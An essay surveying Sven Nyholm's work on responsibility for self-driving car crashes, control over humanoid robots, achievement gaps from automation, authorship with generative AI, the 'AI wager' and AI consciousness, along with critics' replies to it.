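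Nyholm offers five questions for finding the responsible humans, and in the Tesla crash the answers differ. Two of them are who was supervising the car and who could have stopped it or taken over. If the man was in a position to supervise, as Tesla said, the answer to both is the man. The third is whose preferences about driving style the car was following, and since Tesla designed the system, the answer is largely the company. The fourth is who better understood how the car worked, which was also the company. The fifth is who was better placed to observe the car's behaviour on the road. The man was there, but a manufacturer that monitors its cars may know more about their typical mistakes. The answers therefore only partly support Tesla's statement. A driver may be responsible for failing to intervene while the company is responsible for a sensor that could not detect the truck.

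Roos de Jong's 2020 reply starts from the possibility that the answers to Nyholm's questions will be different people. She agrees with him that cars do not act independently of humans. But an owner who wants to go shopping and a company that determines how the car drives are not working as a team, and several other firms may have written parts of the software. Identifying everyone involved does not show how much blame each deserves, and their combined blame may not match the harm. She concludes that responsibility gaps and retribution gaps can remain.

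Nyholm had already conceded that dividing responsibility in such cases is very difficult, and did not try to settle it. Difficulty alone is not a responsibility gap, since two people can clearly share the blame for something even if nobody can say exactly how much belongs to each. De Jong's objection is more serious if everyone involved took reasonable care and the crash happened anyway. Nyholm could say that they are still responsible for putting a risky machine on the road, but that may justify compensation without justifying punishment.

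Another objection in the literature is that a car can be supervised without being able to collaborate at all, in which case people are responsible for it as they are for any instrument they use. Most of Nyholm's conclusion would still hold. His own example of the randomising device already suggests that people can be responsible for a machine without collaborating with it.

Driverless taxis are a harder test for the premise about supervision. The passenger chooses the destination but has no duty to watch the road, and may be asleep. If no one else is watching closely enough to intervene in time, the car is not supervised in the sense that a child raking leaves is. Nyholm also counts engineers as supervisors if they monitor a car's performance and update it, which a taxi company can do. But an update after a crash cannot prevent that crash, so his premise holds for the service as a whole,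 but much less clearly for the seconds before a collision.

Nyholm's conclusion may still be easier to defend for self-driving taxis than for private cars. If one company owns the taxis, runs the software and decides where they may drive, that company is the answer to most of his five questions. De Jong's problem of dividing blame then arises mainly among the company's employees and suppliers, and an injured pedestrian at least knows whom to hold responsible.

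### From cars to humanlike robots

In *Humans and Robots* (2020), Nyholm asks more generally how robots should behave around people and how people should behave around robots. According to Durt's (2022) review of the same title, Nyholm argues that human minds, ethics and laws developed long before there were robots and are not well suited to dealing with them. Because this mismatch can harm people or put them at risk, he argues that people should, for their own sake, adapt robots to human nature or adapt themselves to robots.

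One source of the mismatch is "mind-reading", the habit of explaining behaviour by attributing mental states to whoever or whatever is acting. It helps explain why people might see a car as an independent decision-maker and overlook the humans behind it. Durt finds the general conclusion plausible but complains that the book does not connect it systematically to its individual cases. He also points out that people may adapt to robots just by learning what a particular robot can do, without becoming more like robots themselves.

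The car paper treats human control over machines as desirable. Nyholm qualified this in a later paper on what he calls the "new control problem", the question of when complete control over robots and AI is unambiguously good. He opens with the humanoid Tesla Bot, which Elon Musk presented in 2021. Musk said the robot would be friendly, weak enough for a person to overpower and slow enough to run away from. These are sensible safety measures, but Nyholm thinks there is something uncomfortable about wanting complete control over a thing in human form.

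Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who is controlling what. Many philosophers regard self-control as good in itself, as part of virtue or autonomy, whereas controlling another adult is usually wrong. Some AI systems can be seen as extensions of their users' agency, so control over them resembles self-control. For example, a military unit that keeps control of its AI systems shows a kind of discipline. A humanlike robot, however, represents a person, so complete control over it can symbolise the domination of people.

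Nyholm is concerned with what people's treatment of a robot expresses, much as in his suggestion about robots and Kant's humanity formula. He does not think the robot itself is the victim, because he doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds. But giving up control over a powerful humanoid robot could be dangerous, which leaves a dilemma. He recommends not building such robots without a strong reason. He thinks there may be one for Kaspar, a robot used in experimental therapy for autistic children. People who do build humanoid robots could at least show that they would find it wrong to control a real person in this way.

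One published reply is that nobody needs complete control, even over AI, and that considerable control over other people is often legitimate. Employers direct their staff, and teachers stop pupils from smoking in class. Nyholm's own work partly supports this objection, because he modelled the self-driving car on a child raking leaves under a parent's supervision, and he accepts that parents may control small children. He seems troubled by total control over something that looks like an adult, so his argument is stronger against a robot that resembles a servant with no will of its own than against humanoid robots in general.

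### Whether to define AI by agency

In the 2026 debates volume with colleagues, Nyholm objects to defining AI by agency. His objection also applies to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used textbook, which defines AI as the creation of intelligent agents that perceive their surroundings and act effectively to achieve goals.

The objection is mostly consistent with the car paper, where Nyholm readily attributed agency to machines, because agency comes in grades. A self-driving car meets Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent at roughly the basic grade. Neither that definition nor Luciano Floridi's notion of agency without intelligence requires a machine to be able to reason about its conduct or answer for it. But a reader who sees the word "agent" may assume that the machine can do both, and then look for responsibility in the machine.

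Nyholm still uses the thinner notion of agency. In the control paper, he argues that AI systems differ from hammers and frying pans because they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, which allows him to describe them as extensions of human agency. He can consistently leave agency out of the definition of AI, but his account of why control over some AI systems is valuable depends on those systems being at least basic agents.

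## Achievement, authorship and the risks of AI

In his work on cars and robots, Nyholm asks whom to hold responsible when a machine causes harm. He has also asked who deserves credit when a machine does something well. He first asked this about the workplace, because many people hope to achieve something in their jobs.

In their 2020 article on robots at work, Smids, Nyholm and Berkers list five things that make work meaningful: a purpose, relationships with other people, the chance to use and develop skills, self-esteem and recognition, and autonomy. A robot may strengthen or weaken any of these, and the same technology may do both. The later paper on warehouses discusses voice-picking systems, which tell workers which item to collect next. These systems leave pickers less room to use their judgment or develop skills, but they help team leaders make decisions and give them more chances to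 coach.

Nyholm and John Danaher examined how workers can keep their jobs under automation but lose much of what made the work worth doing. Public worry is often about the number of jobs instead. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* cites a 2021 finding that fewer than one in three Europeans thought automation and AI would create more jobs than they destroyed.

### The achievement gap

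Danaher and Nyholm's 2021 paper on the achievement gap begins with Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion of the board game Go. In 2016 he lost a match 4–1 to AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind. He retired in 2019, saying he would not be at the top even if he became the best human player. Danaher and Nyholm think automation can cause a similar loss in ordinary jobs. They follow the philosopher Susan Wolf, who holds that a meaningful activity must be both worthwhile and fulfilling. A job can therefore lack meaning because the workplace does harm, such as arranging illegal arms deals, or because the worker's own part is trivial, such as stapling papers.

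They judge achievements by four conditions:

- The value of the output. A more valuable result is a greater achievement, other things being equal, though winning at Go counts even if it makes the world neither better nor worse.
- The person's causal contribution, which has to be significant and not just lucky. Lottery winners do not achieve their wealth, although they bought the tickets.
- The cost of the person's commitment in effort, time, attention or stress. A professional marathon runner may struggle less on the day than a beginner but has spent years training.
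- Voluntariness. Someone who gives money away at gunpoint deserves less credit than someone who gives it freely.

Danaher and Nyholm weigh these four together and do not treat all of them as strictly necessary. Finishing a marathon is an achievement even for someone who ran it under threat. Making a task harder for no reason does not make completing it a greater achievement, and finding an easier way to do it can itself be an achievement.

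If a machine takes over a whole job, the worker loses the achievements that went with it. Other people go on working alongside machines. Some maintain the machines, and Danaher and Nyholm compare them to a musician's road crew, who are necessary to the performance but don't perform. Others follow a machine's instructions, like an Amazon warehouse worker who walks a route planned by an algorithm. These workers contribute less to the valuable result than they otherwise could. Their work also tends to require less thought and skill, since saving human effort is a main reason for automating. Automation has little effect on how voluntary work is, because many people already work out of necessity.

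An Uber driver might object that the software has made the job harder in other ways, for example by requiring longer hours to earn a decent wage. Danaher and Nyholm reply that extra hardship does not make an achievement greater if it is pointless or goes into less valuable tasks.

Danaher and Nyholm think that even people who design and supervise machines can lose achievements when a machine learns for itself. AlphaGo's designers did not work out its winning moves, some of which surprised them. This part of the argument is less convincing, because the designers did build a program that could beat one of the world's best players, which was arguably a greater achievement than winning a match. Whether there is an achievement gap depends on whether the output in question is the moves or the program.

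In *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, Scripter distinguishes a weak version of the thesis, that automation may create some achievement gaps, from a strong version, that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement on balance. Danaher and Nyholm's examples support the weak version well. To establish the strong version, Danaher and Nyholm would also have to count the achievements that automation makes possible, including those of people who move into new kinds of work.

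In his 2021 reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Daniel Tigard shares Danaher and Nyholm's general concern about meaningful work but finds several conceptual ambiguities in the idea of an achievement gap. One difficulty is that they present it as the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap. After a fatal crash, the victim's family can reasonably demand that somebody answer for it. If a machine produces something good and nobody deserves praise, nobody has a similar complaint about the result, though a displaced worker may well have a complaint about a lost opportunity.

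Danaher and Nyholm consider four remedies and see problems with each. Employers could strengthen other sources of meaning, such as autonomy or friendship at work, but these may mean little to someone whose tasks are trivial, and automation can also bring fewer colleagues and more surveillance. Employers could also keep some human work in the product, for example by letting workers in an automated furniture factory carve their own designs into the tables, though this depends on customers wanting it. People could think of achievements as belonging to teams, but that would not help workers whose part in the team has become marginal. Finally, people could look for achievement outside work, in sport, art or family projects. Danaher and Nyholm suggest that this may be the ultimate solution, partly because people choose such activities more freely than their jobs, but they concede that machines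 can create achievement gaps there too.

### A mathematical discovery

A case from mathematics is a good test of the four conditions, though Nyholm does not apply them to it himself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among *n* points in a plane grows only slightly faster than *n*: for any ε > 0, it is at most *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The disproof shows that it can grow faster than that.

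The result is clearly valuable, and nothing suggests that anyone involved acted unwillingly. The causal contribution is harder to assess. OpenAI's researchers built the model, but the model found the proof, so they are in much the same position as AlphaGo's designers. They deserve credit for making a system that can do such mathematics, but not for the ideas in the proof. They also invested heavily, but presumably mostly in the system as a whole and not in this problem. The nine mathematicians made a skilled contribution by checking the proof.

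There is an achievement gap in Scripter's weak sense, because no human deserves the credit a human discoverer would have had. Mathematicians who hoped to settle the question have also lost the chance to do so first. But the philosopher Daniel Greco, as summarised by Weinberg (2026) in *Mini-Heap*, points out that if people lose something significant when AI makes a discovery before they do, they seem to have gained something significant too. The loss is large only because the result is worth having, and every mathematician can now build on it.

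### Credit, blame and authorship

In 2023, Nyholm, Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and others extended the question of credit to generative AI by proposing a credit-blame asymmetry. Someone who asks a chatbot for an article about a medicine and publishes it unread deserves little praise if the article is excellent, because they contributed almost no skill or effort. But if the article recommends a dangerous dose, they are to blame for not checking it. Credit depends largely on a person's contribution, while carelessness is enough for blame. Users therefore cannot excuse themselves by pointing out how little they did, since their lack of effort may be what makes them blameworthy.

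Something similar happens when a manager signs a report that an assistant wrote, except that the assistant can then claim the credit. Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, discusses the philosopher Kyle van Oosterum's principle that if it is acceptable to ask a human to do something, it is acceptable, other things being equal, to have a language model do it. Writers may use AI to transcribe interviews or suggest cuts, but they may not present an article it wrote as their own, and they remain responsible for any errors. Nyholm could accept all of this, but the principle does not settle how much credit writers deserve for a text produced with permitted help.

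Nyholm is writing a short book on AI and authorship for the series Cambridge Elements. In an interview with K.B. Miller, *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines* (2026), he said its thesis is that the less a person does and the more AI does, the weaker the person's claim to be the author. He thinks authorship comes in degrees, so someone can be fully the author of a text or only "kind of" its author. He does not think it makes sense to regard the AI as an author, so some texts will have none. He told Miller that this might be fine, although he described himself as "old school" and fond of authors. He contrasted himself with his friend David Gunkel, who is more pragmatic and regards writing with AI as a new type of product.

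As stated, the thesis is about how much a person does, but the kind of contribution seems to matter more. A student who takes an argument from a chatbot and rewords it has chosen every word, but has a weaker claim to the essay's ideas than one who works out the argument and lets the chatbot polish the prose. The achievement paper distinguishes between people who direct a machine and people who follow its instructions, which suggests a way to refine the thesis.

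Some publications list ChatGPT as a co-author, and Nyholm asks what this co-author would be. He draws on the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who points out that different data centres may handle successive questions in one chatbot conversation, perhaps because a specialised version of the model answers some of them. The co-author could then be the whole network, including the general model and its copies running in different places, or the network could be too scattered to count as an identifiable individual. Nyholm calls this the "elusive author problem".

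Nyholm thinks the design of chatbots hides the problem, because using one feels like texting a person. Some users treat a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner and then, moments later, as a tool for writing an essay that they hand in as their own. Miller asked whether people also switch roles with each other. Nyholm agreed that this is natural and gave the example of a doctor who operates on a friend and plays tennis with him a few weeks later. But the friend in that example is one identifiable person throughout.

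Being scattered does not alone rule out authorship, since a research institute with offices in several cities can publish a report under its own name. Unlike a chatbot, though, the institute has members who can defend or withdraw the report. In his earlier work on cars, Nyholm argued that a car cannot understand criticism and change its conduct in response, which offers a similar reason to deny that AI is an author. But chatbots do respond to criticism, at least in words, so he would need to explain why this falls short of answering for a text.

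AI can also imitate a particular person, and in 2024 Danaher and Nyholm asked whether such digital duplicates might make people less scarce and therefore less valuable. If a duplicate can answer a professor's students at any hour, her advice is no longer limited by her time. Cristina Voinea and colleagues responded by considering scarcity in relationships, where a friend's attention may matter partly because it is limited. Björn Lundgren also criticised the argument, and Nyholm answered them in November 2024 in *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*. The worry is most plausible for a person's services, because copies could make a professor's advice plentiful without creating a second professor who remembers her students or keeps her promises to them.

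### The AI wager

Nyholm's 2026 book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* discusses responsibility, authorship, digital duplicates and the ethics of gambling with the future of humanity. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi has reviewed it, and Nyholm published a reply in the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective* in October 2026.

Nyholm explained what he calls the AI wager in The Creative Process' *The Ethics of AI w/ SVEN NYHOLM*, a podcast interview given before the book came out. He said people are betting that AI will solve many of their problems, from medical research to planning their lives, and will make everything better. At the same time, he said, "we're gambling, at the extreme end, with the future of humanity". He did not predict how the wager would turn out.

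Imposing a risk on others is different from taking it oneself, and the people who would suffer if AI went badly wrong include many who never agreed to the gamble and some who are not yet born. Nyholm's use of "we" in describing the gamble can obscure this, since a fairly small number of companies and governments make the most important decisions. He and Smids wanted a broad negotiation over accident algorithms, and the case for one seems at least as strong here, where the possible loss is much larger and nobody could learn from the mistake.

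The image of a single wager can also misleadingly suggest that society must accept or reject AI as a whole. A hospital can use AI to read scans without anyone building a system powerful enough to threaten humanity. Someone could reasonably accept the risks of using AI in hospitals but not those of building such a system.

Anyone who takes the larger risk needs some way to reduce it. Nyholm's book covers both value alignment and the problem of control. He and Danaher also discussed the two together in a 2023 episode of their podcast *This Is Technology Ethics*, as MCML reported. Control lets people stop a system that behaves badly, while alignment is meant to ensure that it behaves well in the first place.

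A well-aligned humanoid robot would need less control, but alignment might not solve Nyholm's dilemma about controlling such robots. A robot designed to want whatever its owner wants would resemble a perfectly willing servant, which could symbolise domination just as much as controlling it would. Aligning the robot with moral values instead would avoid some of this problem, but people would then have to agree on the values.

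### Consciousness and regulation

In the second part of Miller's interview, published on 25 November 2026, Nyholm said he found it hard to believe there would be conscious AI any time soon. One reason is that consciousness in humans and animals still has no good explanation, so it is difficult to say what a machine would need. Another is that chatbots can talk about experiences without having any. People write a great deal about their own conscious states, and a model trained on their writing will reproduce the pattern when prompted. This is a good reason not to take a chatbot's word that it is conscious, but it does not show that the chatbot isn't, because a conscious system trained on the same text might produce the same sentences.

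Nyholm also thinks consciousness probably requires a body, or at least hardware with sensors that interacts with its surroundings. Miller asked about world models, AI systems that represent how an environment works and changes. Nyholm replied that such a model may be necessary, but that the system must also experience the environment. Having sensors and responding to them may not be enough either. He recalled that in 2021 Elon Musk described self-driving cars as "semi-conscious robots on wheels". The cars have bodies and react to traffic, but Nyholm left open whether that makes them conscious.

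Dreams are a difficulty for this view, since people have vivid experiences while taking in very little from their surroundings. Nyholm could answer that a dreaming brain belongs to a body and draws on years of interaction with the world. But then it is less clear why a system trained on records of other people's interactions could not be conscious. Machines may also meet the embodiment requirement before long, because engineers can connect a language model to a robot with cameras and touch sensors. If Nyholm would still doubt that such a robot is conscious, his argument depends mainly on the requirement that it experience its surroundings, and nobody can yet explain such experience.

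Nyholm expects the disagreement about whether AI is conscious to last. He borrows the phrase "debatably conscious" from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and fears that there will soon be AI systems that are conscious according to some respectable theories but not others. Experts already disagree about whether AI is intelligent. In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two computer scientists argued in *Nature* that AI has reached human-level intelligence. According to Nyholm, Gary Marcus and others objected that this changes the definition of intelligence, while Luciano Floridi and Yann LeCun hold that AI is not intelligent at all.

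The dispute about intelligence is at least partly about words, and Nyholm avoids it by defining AI functionally, only in terms of the tasks a system can perform. It is harder to avoid the dispute about consciousness, because whether a machine is conscious affects whether it can be harmed by what people do to it.

Nyholm told Miller that AI is very hard to regulate because lawmakers face conflicting theories about what the systems are, and people react to them in very different ways. There is also little evidence yet about the long-term effects of chatbots. For comparison, he mentioned a report, which he hoped was reliable, that Norway had given schoolchildren iPads for ten years before finding that their vocabulary and reading had suffered. Today's chatbots have not been around that long, but he said early studies of their effects on young people did not look very good.

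Expert disagreement about consciousness matters most for laws that would protect AI systems themselves, such as a ban on mistreating them or switching them off. A government can restrict children's use of chatbots if it finds that chatbots harm learning, whether or not they are conscious.
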